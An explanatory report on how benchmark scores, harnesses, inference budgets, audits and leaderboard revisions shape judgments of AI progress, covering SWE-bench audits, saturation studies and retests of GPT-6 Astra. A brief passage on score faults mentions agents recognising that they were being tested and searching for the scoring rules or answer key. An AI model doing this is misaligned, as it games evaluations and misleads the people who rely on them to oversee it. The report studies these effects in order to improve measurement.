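# Do Public Benchmark Scores and Product Reception Track AI Capability Progress?

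## Capability, scores, reception and market value

People outside the AI companies judge the pace of AI progress mostly by new models' scores on published tests and by their public reception. Reception covers reviews, the votes of users who compare a model with its rivals, usage and sales. Investors follow both test scores and reception, so both affect the share prices of the companies that build AI models and of those that supply the chips and data centres.

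Capability is what an AI system can do with a good set-up and enough computing time, whether or not any test shows it. Nobody observes it directly, so people infer it from scores, reviews and sales. Any of these can rise while the others stay flat.

### How a score comes about

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators use to compare models. The simplest benchmarks are sets of questions, such as GPQA Diamond, which has 198 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science. The evaluator's program sends each question to the model with a short instruction, extracts the chosen letter from the reply and reports the percentage correct.

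Many newer benchmarks test coding agents, models that write, run and correct code over many steps with little supervision. SWE-bench Verified gives the agent real bug reports from public software projects. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that a repair counts only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others.

An agent also needs a harness, or scaffold, which is the software that provides the model's tools, memory, prompts and limits during a test. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that runs many benchmarks, reports that changing the harness on SWE-bench Verified moved the result by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch AI was less concerned about the wording of simple questions. One model's average on GPQA Diamond ranged from 74% to 80% across different prompts and settings,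 a spread that chance alone can produce on 198 questions.

Scores also depend on the inference budget, the amount of computing a model may use while it works on a task. Evaluators often count it in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) puts the usual limit at about 64,000 tokens for a question from Humanity's Last Exam, which contains expert-level questions, and about a million for a problem from FrontierMath, which contains hard mathematics problems. A model that runs out of tokens scores zero on the problem, even if it could have solved it with a larger budget.

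The scoring rule can matter as much as any of this. If an agent succeeds at a task in 75% of attempts and gets three tries, it has about a 98% chance of passing when one success is enough (1 − 0.25³), but about a 42% chance when all three must succeed (0.75³). The first rule suits a programmer who can throw away bad drafts, and the second suits a company whose customers expect the same service every time. Infrastructure errors can also affect scores. When Anthropic ran the agent test Terminal-Bench 2.0 on a Google cloud cluster, as many as 6% of tasks failed because of such errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability.

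A score therefore depends on the model, the harness, the budget and the rule together. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* that treating a score as evidence of capability is already an inference, because it assumes a theory of what capability is and how it appears in a test. That inference depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can undermine construct validity because the model may be reciting answers it has already seen.

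A benchmark also becomes less useful as it saturates, meaning that the best models score so close together, usually near the top, that the test no longer separates them. The essay *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a toy model that converts scores on FrontierMath's hardest tier into a capability index, a single number for each AI model estimated from its scores on many benchmarks. A score of 50% places an AI model on the index to within about 0.75 points, while a score of 95% places it only to within about 4. The essay warns against taking the particular curves seriously, but the loss of precision near the top is general.

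### From capability to share price

Capability affects market value in four steps, any of which can fail. Capability shows up in benchmark scores, scores shape product reception, reception brings revenue, and revenue supports a share price.

A small inference budget can make a benchmark score understate a model's capability. The Last Ones, a test from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), requires an agent to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated computer network. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished the test on a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at one million would have recorded a failure for every model.

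Scores guide reception only when buyers can compare them, and companies publish many scores with little detail about how they got them. In the first week of September 2026, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, did not believe the ranking that the published scores alone might suggest, with Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 the best model for agentic coding and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 far behind, and blamed missing information about harnesses, prompts and methods. Even honest, comparable scores may stop mattering to buyers when the leading companies' scores are close. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found the top four companies within 25 points of each other on Arena, a site where people vote on competing models' answers. Under the chess formula that inspired Arena's ratings, a 25-point lead means winning about 54 contests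 in 100. Stanford HAI expects cost and reliability to matter more to users when scores are this close. The Information's *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers* covers developers' waning interest in the newest models.

A well-liked model can still earn little if it costs more than the work is worth. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks. Companies and analysts usually quote annualized revenue, which is revenue from a recent short period scaled up to a year. A company that took in $1 billion last month has annualized revenue of $12 billion, even if it takes in less next month.

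Share prices depend on the profits that investors expect, and news of better AI can lower those expectations. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which performed strongly compared with costlier systems. Investors worried that cheaper training would undercut existing business models. Major US technology stocks temporarily lost over a trillion dollars in value, according to Stanford HAI, even though AI capability had improved. Since AI shares began to sell off in autumn 2026, people have discussed a market correction, which is a fall of 10% or more from a recent high.

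Some capability bypasses most of this chain, at least for a while. AI companies use AI for their own engineering and research (internal automation), and they can do so with models that no outsider has tested, reviewed or bought.

### Why capability has no natural unit

The slope of a chart of benchmark scores over time shows the rate of capability progress only if equal distances up the vertical axis stand for equal amounts of capability. Unlike degrees Celsius, percentage points on a benchmark don't meet this condition, because the score gained from a given improvement depends on which tasks the test's designers chose. If they included sixty problems that can all be solved with one technique, a model that learns the technique will gain many points at once. If they included no problems between the moderately hard and the very hard, a model can improve a good deal while its score barely rises.

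The level of a score depends just as much on the choice of benchmark. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the best model had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026. In early November, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) published a new benchmark in *GDPx*, covering work in chip design, biology, finance and other fields where they expect advanced AI to be worth most, and the best model scored 12%. Neither percentage measures how far AI has progressed toward an endpoint.

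If four successive models score 50%, 70%, 85% and 95% on the same test, the gains are 20, 15 and 10 points, and progress seems to be slowing. Each score p can also be expressed as log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures.

| Score | Gain in points | Successes per failure | Log-odds | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | | 1.0 | 0.00 | |
| 70% | 20 | 2.3 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
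| 85% | 15 | 5.7 | 1.73 | 0.89 |
| 95% | 10 | 19.0 | 2.94 | 1.21 |

The steps now grow, and the same four models seem to be speeding up. (The last column comes from unrounded figures.)

There is a decent argument for the second scale. The last step cuts failures by a factor of three, from 15 in a hundred to 5, while the first cuts them from 50 to 30. There is also a standard statistical model of tests in which the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(C−D)), where C is the test-taker's ability and D is the task's difficulty. If the model holds and every task has the same difficulty, the log-odds equal C − D, and the last column measures gains in ability.

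But the formula is an assumption, and four scores cannot confirm it. The S-shaped curve derived from the bell curve looks almost the same on a chart, but using it changes the three steps to 0.52, 0.51 and 0.61, which is closer to a steady pace with a small jump at the end. If the test has 100 tasks, the sampling error on the log-odds steps is about 0.30, 0.36 and 0.54, larger than the differences between the steps. The four scores are compatible with slowing, steady or accelerating progress, depending on which formula is used.

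Some scales may still be better for forecasting than others. Todd admits underestimating progress, partly by thinking in percentage points. On a logarithmic curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%, but Todd had treated it more like one from 10% to 12%. The log-odds scale gives roughly the same result, with the three rises equal to 0.71, 0.81 and 0.20 respectively. Todd's forecasts improved after the correction, which is a practical reason to prefer such a scale at the low end of a test, though it doesn't establish that the scale measures capability.

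A capability index has the same problem, since its builders also have to assume a curve. The time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability (usually 50%), comes closer to avoiding it. Hours are real units, so a four-hour task is twice as long as a two-hour one. But a model with twice the time horizon is not necessarily twice as capable. If it were, each doubling would be as large an advance as all previous progress since the first computers, and doublings now happen within months of each other. Few people who use successive models would say that each advance is that large.

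### What remains without a unit

If two models take the same test with the same harness and budget, and one scores clearly higher, it is probably better on average at tasks of that kind, whatever scale the scores use. It may still be worse at some of them. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the set of tests.

Milestones and lags also stay the same however the scale is stretched. A model either completes The Last Ones or does not, so the date of the first success does not depend on the scale. If one company's model reaches a given score in March and a rival's reaches it in September, the rival was six months behind on that test.

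Arithmetic is also meaningful for quantities that have their own units, as long as the conclusions are about those quantities. An evaluator can say that a task now takes half as many tokens, or that an engineer finishes it in three hours instead of five. Revenue in dollars can literally double, but it measures what customers pay, which depends on prices and habits as well as on what the models can do.

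### Two readings of the same signals

Some observers hold that scores overstate progress. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Tom Adamczewski, who builds benchmarks there, said that if he had been told in 2020 that AI would answer questions like those in GPQA, he would have predicted far larger economic effects than occurred when models reached 50%. He made a similar point about GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, whose scores rose without a matching change in productivity statistics. It may not be possible to capture long, messy work in a benchmark at all. Contamination and favorable test set-ups can also raise scores, so a good deal of an increase may come from the test rather than from greater capability.

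Adamczewski's colleague Greg Burnham replied that people had expected too much. A high score on GPQA Diamond shows that a model can answer self-contained science questions, and high-scoring models do. GDPval likewise tests whether a model can produce a finished file from supplied documents, which is a small part of most jobs. Burnham thus answers the charge that the scores are false, but concedes that readers who treat them as forecasts of economic change will be disappointed.

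Scores and muted launches could instead understate progress. The best evidence for this comes from varying inference budgets. On AISI's short cybersecurity tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' time horizon at an 80% success rate from roughly 2 hours to 14. The trend over the past year's models was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. If that holds widely, tests with a fixed budget understate capability more with each generation of models.

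It is less certain how widely this holds. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. McFadyen and colleagues also let models submit up to 999 answers per attempt and, in one of their two main conditions, told them whether each answer was right. Scores earned with that help are not comparable to scores for a first answer. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, such as by running code or testing an exploit, and much commercial work can't be checked this way.

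Reviewers can be disappointed by a launch for reasons other than a weak model. Kan and colleagues called Fable 5.2 smart but expensive, which is partly a complaint about price. Users whose tasks the previous model already handled will also see little difference in the next one, even if it is much better at other tasks. Todd adds that superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. This faster growth doesn't show that benchmarks understated progress, but it fits poorly with the idea that customers had lost interest.

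The two readings partly concern different steps between capability and market value, and both may be true of the same model. An agent given 50 million tokens might solve many more of a test's tasks than its published score suggests, and still be of little use in a job where nobody has written down what a correct result looks like.

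## Audits of benchmarks

A benchmark score can mislead even when evaluators use the same harness and budget, because some tasks may be faulty or the models may have seen the answers. Researchers look for these problems by rechecking individual tasks and by comparing many benchmarks. OpenAI rechecked two coding benchmarks on which it had reported its own models' scores and found serious faults in both.

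### The SWE-bench Verified case

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, takes its bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. It grades a repair with the tests that programmers wrote for the original fix, which the model cannot see. These tests sometimes reject a different fix that works equally well. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a subset meant to avoid such errors. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500.

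Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by February 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to determine whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found that 59.4% of these problems had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or person.

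In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow because they required details of the original fix. One problem is to make a diagram-drawing tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem, so a working solution that uses another name fails with an import error. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the problem didn't mention. For example, one original fix corrected three bugs in a mathematical function, and the tests cover all three, but the problem describes only one. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

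The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems that o3 struggled with, so it amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the whole test. OpenAI did not audit the other 362, where one would expect to find tests that accept wrong answers. If nobody could pass the 82 faulty problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best model was already within three points of that.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the bug report doesn't explicitly request, and the model's written reasoning identified roughly which release of the software had introduced it. A faulty test like this can raise the score of a model that has memorized the original fix, because the fix contains the names that the tests require. Thirty-one problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score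 had gained in the previous six months. Memorization could therefore account for the whole gain, but OpenAI hasn't shown that it produced all 31 successes.

OpenAI then searched for memorised answers more systematically. For every problem in the test, it used GPT-5 to prompt three models (a chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview) for up to 15 turns, changing the approach between turns. All three reproduced the original fix or the wording of the problem for at least some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment from the old code word for word. GPT-5 was given the answers, so its prompts could have leaked them, although another model checked for this. OpenAI doesn't report how many problems were contaminated, so the size of the effect is unknown.

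OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same. Epoch AI still runs 484 of the benchmark's 500 problems, but now labels it "Flawed" on its benchmark page.

### The replacement had faults too

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a similar test with longer tasks, but later withdrew the recommendation. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* used an automated filter to pick out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated these, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken. Human engineers, five to a task, marked 249 tasks as broken, or 34.1% of the test. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

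A "broken" task isn't always impossible to pass. If 34.1% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every other task would score 65.9%, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed broken tasks worth at least 14% of the test. Many of these probably had tests that let incomplete work through, which was the engineers' most common complaint for 9.4% of the benchmark. Even if the model passed all of that 9.4%, it must also have passed about 5% of the benchmark where the main fault was something else, whether by luck, memory or a good guess at what the tests checked.

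By the same numbers, the faults can explain at most 34 of the 57 points gained, and only if the early models failed every broken task and the later ones passed them all. At least 23 points came from tasks that the filter or the engineers had cleared. Memorization could still have helped with those tasks, but OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of it in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. So a good part of the rise was most likely real, although OpenAI no longer recommends the test.

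### Levels and trends

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, give a formula that helps to sort these faults. They write a model's score as

s = q + ξ + ε/B

where q is the model's true quality, ξ is a systematic bias, ε is random noise and B is the benchmark's validity. (Adding q to the rest assumes that quality and scores share a scale, which is a convenience.) The measured gain from one model to its successor is then the true gain, plus any change in ξ, plus noise. If contamination adds ten points to both models, their levels are wrong but the gain between them is right. If it adds two points to the older model and ten to the newer one, the trend is wrong as well.

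| Fault | Effect on the level | Effect on the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Raises it | Steepens it while newer models remember more of the answers |
| Tuning to the test | Raises it | Steepens it while developers put in more effort |
| Finding the answer key | Raises it | Steepens it if better agents are also better at searching |
| Tests that accept incomplete work | Raises it | Usually flattens it a little, since weaker models benefit too |
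| Tests that reject correct work | Lowers it | Small at first, then a false plateau |
| A ceiling | Hides differences among the best models | Flattens it near the top |

Tuning to the test means training a model on tasks in the same style as the test's, which may bring real improvement on such tasks but little on anything else. Agents have also recognised that they were being tested, or searched for the scoring rules. Faults that raise scores are a bigger problem for measuring a trend because they can all grow from one generation of models to the next, whereas a faulty task stays the same until someone fixes it.

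Tests that reject correct work distort a benchmark's trend little while scores are low, but badly once models solve most of the sound tasks. Suppose that 16.4% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible. A model that solves 90% of the sound tasks scores 75.2%, and one that solves 99% of them scores 82.8%. The second model fails a tenth as many sound tasks, but its score is less than eight points higher. The gain in log-odds is 2.40 on the sound tasks and only 0.46 on the full benchmark. SWE-bench Verified may have been in roughly this state before OpenAI's audit, though memorised fixes may also have raised scores on some of the flawed tasks. Its last six months of scores are therefore poor evidence either for or against a slowdown.

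When people use audits to argue about AI in general, it matters whether the faults found raise scores or lower them. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, hold that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible, and use OpenAI's audit to answer those who point to rising scores. The audit's evidence of memorised fixes supports their argument. But the 59.4% figure, which they also cite, mostly counts problems whose tests reject correct solutions, which is a reason to think the models were better than their scores. They also contrast scores above 70% on SWE-bench Verified with roughly 23% on SWE-Bench Pro at its release. They grant that the new tasks were harder but don't mention how quickly the best models went on to pass 80%.

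Landgrebe and Smith offer stronger evidence when they cite a review of 55 studies, which concluded that no method reliably detects contamination across all types of contamination, levels of access to a model and stages of training. Auditors can sometimes show that a model was trained on an answer, but they can rarely rule this out.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard come with an audit trail containing audit results, the hidden requirements that tests assume, checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset. The second score would help most with interpreting trends. If a new model gained ten points on the full test but only two on the cleaner subset, readers would have reason to doubt the larger gain. The subset would be smaller than the full test, though, so a difference of a few points could easily be due to chance.

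### Saturation in 60 benchmarks

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) studied how often benchmarks saturate, using 60 text-only benchmarks taken mainly from AI developers' launch documents and widely cited papers. By its definition, a saturated benchmark has top scores that are close both to each other and to the highest level that seems attainable.

To measure this they take the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, and divide the gap by an estimate of its standard error:

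R = (s₁ − s₅) / √{[s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n}

where n is the number of items in the test. The saturation index is e^(−R²), which equals 1 when the two scores are identical and falls towards 0 as they separate. They treat an index of at least 0.7 as high, which means that the gap between first and fifth place is less than about 0.6 standard errors. By this measure 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high saturation, and 14 of those reached 0.9 or more.

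The standard error in this index uses √n where an ordinary one would use n. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root so that a few very large tests wouldn't dominate. On a test with 500 items, a best score of 80% and a fifth-best of 75%, their index is 0.85, which they class as high. With n it would be 0.03, which they class as low. When they recalculated the index with n, the order of the benchmarks from least to most saturated hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The finding that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated therefore depends heavily on the choice of √n, while comparisons between benchmarks are less sensitive to it.

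The index also uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so it counts five models stuck at 30% as saturated, just as it does five models at 98%. Akhtar and colleagues call the low plateau stagnation and point out that it can end when a new kind of model arrives. If the test is valid, a plateau at the top may simply mean that models have mastered the task.

Their results on what delays saturation are more modest than the abstract suggests. Benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age, and a few, such as the reasoning tests ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, still separated the top models after long use. Larger tests were also less saturated, partly because the formula gives them a lower index for any given gap. The saturated share rose from 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old to 54.5% among those more than five years old. That trend was not statistically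 significant by itself, but age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation in a regression that controlled for other properties.

Benchmarks with open-ended questions resisted saturation no better than multiple-choice ones. Keeping test questions secret made no measurable difference either, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions, too few to conclude much. Secrecy could still reduce contamination without preventing saturation, since a model can reach the top of a secret test without having trained on its questions.

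Esposito and Zhang's model helps explain why expert curation is valuable. In it, a task separates AI models best when its difficulty is close to the best models' ability, so useful tasks become harder as models improve, and fewer people can write them. (Their data on how scarce these people are come from micro1, a vendor with an interest in the answer.) OpenAI's audits complicate this, because they show that faulty tasks are also concentrated among the hardest ones. Models gradually solve the sound tasks but not the impossible ones, so the hardest remaining tasks may be mostly faulty.

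### Whether tests measure what their names promise

A benchmark can lack construct validity even if its scoring is perfect and scores still have plenty of room to rise. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how 445 benchmark papers dealt with construct validity. They searched the proceedings of leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences up to 2024, used a language model for a first screening, and gave the remaining papers to 29 expert reviewers.

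Of the papers, 78.2% defined the ability they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53.4% offered some evidence that the test was valid. One of the review's examples is AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its problems therefore use numbers that are easy to handle, and a good score would not predict performance on larger numbers.

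These figures describe what researchers wrote in their papers, and a test may be valid even if its authors never argue that it is. The coding also involved a lot of judgment. When two reviewers assessed the same paper, their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52, where 1 would be perfect. The figures also don't show whether scores are too high or too low. But they weaken the inference from "this model gained 20 points on a reasoning benchmark" to "this model reasons better", especially when the benchmark's authors have no agreed definition of reasoning.

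In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) tried to measure validity with methods from psychometrics, the science of psychological testing. Psychologists can't observe a trait such as extraversion directly, so they infer it from the pattern of answers to many imperfect questions. Their latent factor models assume that a few hidden traits explain why some answers are correlated. When applied directly to AI, latent factor models tend to produce one dominant factor that mostly reflects size, because larger AI models do better at nearly everything.

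Computer scientists instead use scaling laws, which predict performance from a model's size. Kearns argues that the versions they use to extract capabilities ignore measurement error, and so treat the quirks of particular benchmarks as ability. The thesis combines scaling laws with latent factor models. In the combined model, size influences a set of hidden capabilities, which in turn influence the scores, with an allowance for error. Kearns fitted it to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of benchmark results. The combined model predicted scores on tests left out of the fitting more accurately than scaling laws, and described the data more simply than latent factor models.

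If such a model predicts unseen tests better, that is decent evidence that it has found something more general than one benchmark's peculiarities. Kearns also hopes that errors will average out with enough benchmarks. That works for independent errors, such as wrong answers in one test's key, but not for errors that many tests share. If newer AI models have seen more of every public test, the resulting score gains will look just like gains in ability.

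### Rankings that outlast scores

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts most criticisms of benchmarks but thinks benchmarks drove progress anyway. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the same institute, he argues that benchmarks worked because the ranking of models usually carries over from one dataset to another, although their scores rarely do, even when the datasets are similar.

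The evidence comes from image recognition, where the ImageNet dataset dominated the 2010s. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset of the same size from noisy web data and made it as different from ImageNet as they could. They trained the well-known image models on it from scratch, with the same tuning and training budget for each, and the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

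Language models don't get that equal treatment, because each company trains on its own mixture of web text, and some mixtures resemble the test more than others. Hardt compares this to a weaker student who crammed for the exam beating a stronger one who didn't. This is a large concession, since contamination and tuning are the faults that OpenAI found in coding tests, and both can vary by company.

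Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 language models on 24 benchmarks and compared each pair of rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. The average was 0.52. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks disagreed about which of two models was better in 24% of cases. Similar subject matter didn't increase agreement much, as the two mathematics tests had a τ of only 0.55.

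They then gave every model the same extra training on each benchmark's own practice data before testing it. The average τ rose to 0.76, which cuts the disagreements to about 12%, and τ for the mathematics tests rose to 0.84. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a variant that needs no practice data and also brings rankings on the same two mathematics tests closer together. Uneven preparation therefore seems to cause much of the conflict between rankings. But Zhang and colleagues used models with at most 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They also measured potential after extra training, while buyers get, and published leaderboards rank, models as released.

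Hardt sees another problem with leaderboards that combine many different tasks into one ranking. Combining rankings is like counting votes, and no method is perfect. The more varied the tasks, the more the result depends on irrelevant details, and adding a few weak models can change the order of the leaders. On a heavily saturated benchmark, the top models may have no meaningful order anyway, because the gap between first and fifth place is smaller than the measurement uncertainty.

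Cognition's coding test *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) replaced version 1.1. It has larger tasks and stricter criteria for whether a project would accept the code. The company published scores for six models on both versions, so readers can see which results held when the test changed.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
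| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |

Five of the six models kept their order relative to one another, even though three of them had been within a point of each other. SWE-2 fell from third place to last. The rank correlation (τ) between the two versions, both made by the same company, is therefore 0.6. The gaps between scores changed far more than the order. The best model led the worst by 7.6 points on version 1.1 and by 21.6 points on version 2.0. A reader could conclude from the old version that the six models were close competitors, and from the new one that two of them were far ahead.

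*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows how much the choice of benchmarks can affect measurements over time. Zhu built a price index for AI services that adjusts for model quality, as estimated from benchmark scores. Leaving out the benchmarks flagged for contamination barely changed the ranking of the models (the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.998), but it shifted the index's yearly rate of change by 0.49 log points. That shift is two thirds the size of the headline index's decline, which is 0.73 log points (about 52%) a year.

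The ranking held because it depends only on the order of the models, while the price index also depends on how far apart they are. The order is often enough for choosing between two models, but the slope of a chart of AI progress depends on the distances too, so a stable leaderboard doesn't do much to show that the slope is right.

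## Independent retests of the same model

Even when a benchmark's tasks are sound, the same model can get very different scores on it. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and several organisations tested it within a week. Its reported scores on one benchmark were 62.7% and 99.9%. On one capability index, its lead over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, grew from zero to six points in six days.

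### Two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and goal by playing. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline. ARC Prize, the foundation that makes the test, reports Astra's results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The paper gives results in two harnesses, at six settings of reasoning effort (how much the model thinks before it acts).

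| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| high | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| xhigh | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

In the standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, although ARC Prize can't read it. When a session gets long, the adapter uses compaction, which replaces the earlier part with a summary.

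OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued for these two settings in July. It explains that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. With reasoning retained and compaction switched on, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

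The title of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role, since the same two settings took Sol only to 38.3%. The launch table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* is also misleading, because it compares Astra's 99.9% on OpenAI's own harness with Sol's 7.8% on the official one, a gain of 92 points. A footnote mentions Astra's harness but not the mismatch. If both models use the standard harness, the gain is about 55 points. If both keep their reasoning, it is about 62, although Sol's run used the public games and Astra's used a set that ARC Prize doesn't publish. The gain is large by either measure, but the launch table overstates it by about half or more.

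### Old and new vulnerabilities

OpenAI also reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, up from 78.5% for Sol. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack, so models may have read about the vulnerabilities in training. To check, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious vulnerabilities from June to August 2026 in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra scored 39.0% on this version, which still tells the agent which vulnerability to exploit but uses much more recent ones.

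The new tasks may be harder than the old ones, so the 61-point drop doesn't measure contamination. Even a perfect agent might not reach 100%, because some of the 20 new vulnerabilities may not permit the required attack. Sol scored 5.5% on the new test, or 11.5% in a run that hit fewer limits. That put Astra 27 to 34 points ahead on the new vulnerabilities, compared with 21.5 on the old ones. If memorised attacks had produced most of Astra's gain over Sol, its lead should have shrunk. It grew, which suggests the improvement was real, but the evidence is modest because each vulnerability is worth five points and chance could move the lead by ten or more.

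### Three answers from Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of new models, combines its results into an Intelligence Index. *GPT‑6 Astra* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's launch-day results, in which Astra scored 61, level with Sol and five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra was two points ahead of Sol on a separate index for coding agents. OpenAI published nearly the same unflattering result in its own launch table, with 61.2 for Astra and 60.9 for Sol.

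The next day, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the index. It removed GPQA Diamond because it was saturated, added two tests of professional work and doubled the weight of private test sets to 40%. Astra was now four points ahead of Sol. Artificial Analysis then revised the index again, adding a harder version of Terminal-Bench and a test of business workflows. Astra and Fable 5.1 now tied at 53, and Sol scored 47. By 9 September, Artificial Analysis also had Astra seven points ahead of Sol on coding agents.

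Artificial Analysis says it had planned these changes for a later version but brought them forward because models were advancing quickly. Replacing saturated tests is reasonable, but it means a headline like "no better than its predecessor" can depend heavily on when it was written. If the index is a plain weighted average, two components with 15% of the weight supply about four of Astra's six points. They are the harder Terminal-Bench and the rate at which a model gives a wrong answer instead of "I don't know", which fell from 92% for Sol to 51% for Astra.

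The individual tests are more reassuring. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, OpenAI reported 57.9% for Astra and 37.3% for Sol. Artificial Analysis, an outside evaluator, found 59.1% and 39.9%, reproducing both the scores and the gap between them to within about three points. A small lead, however, can easily reverse in a retest. On the coding test DeepSWE, OpenAI reported Astra 1.4 points ahead of Sol, while Artificial Analysis found it four points behind, possibly on a different version of the test.

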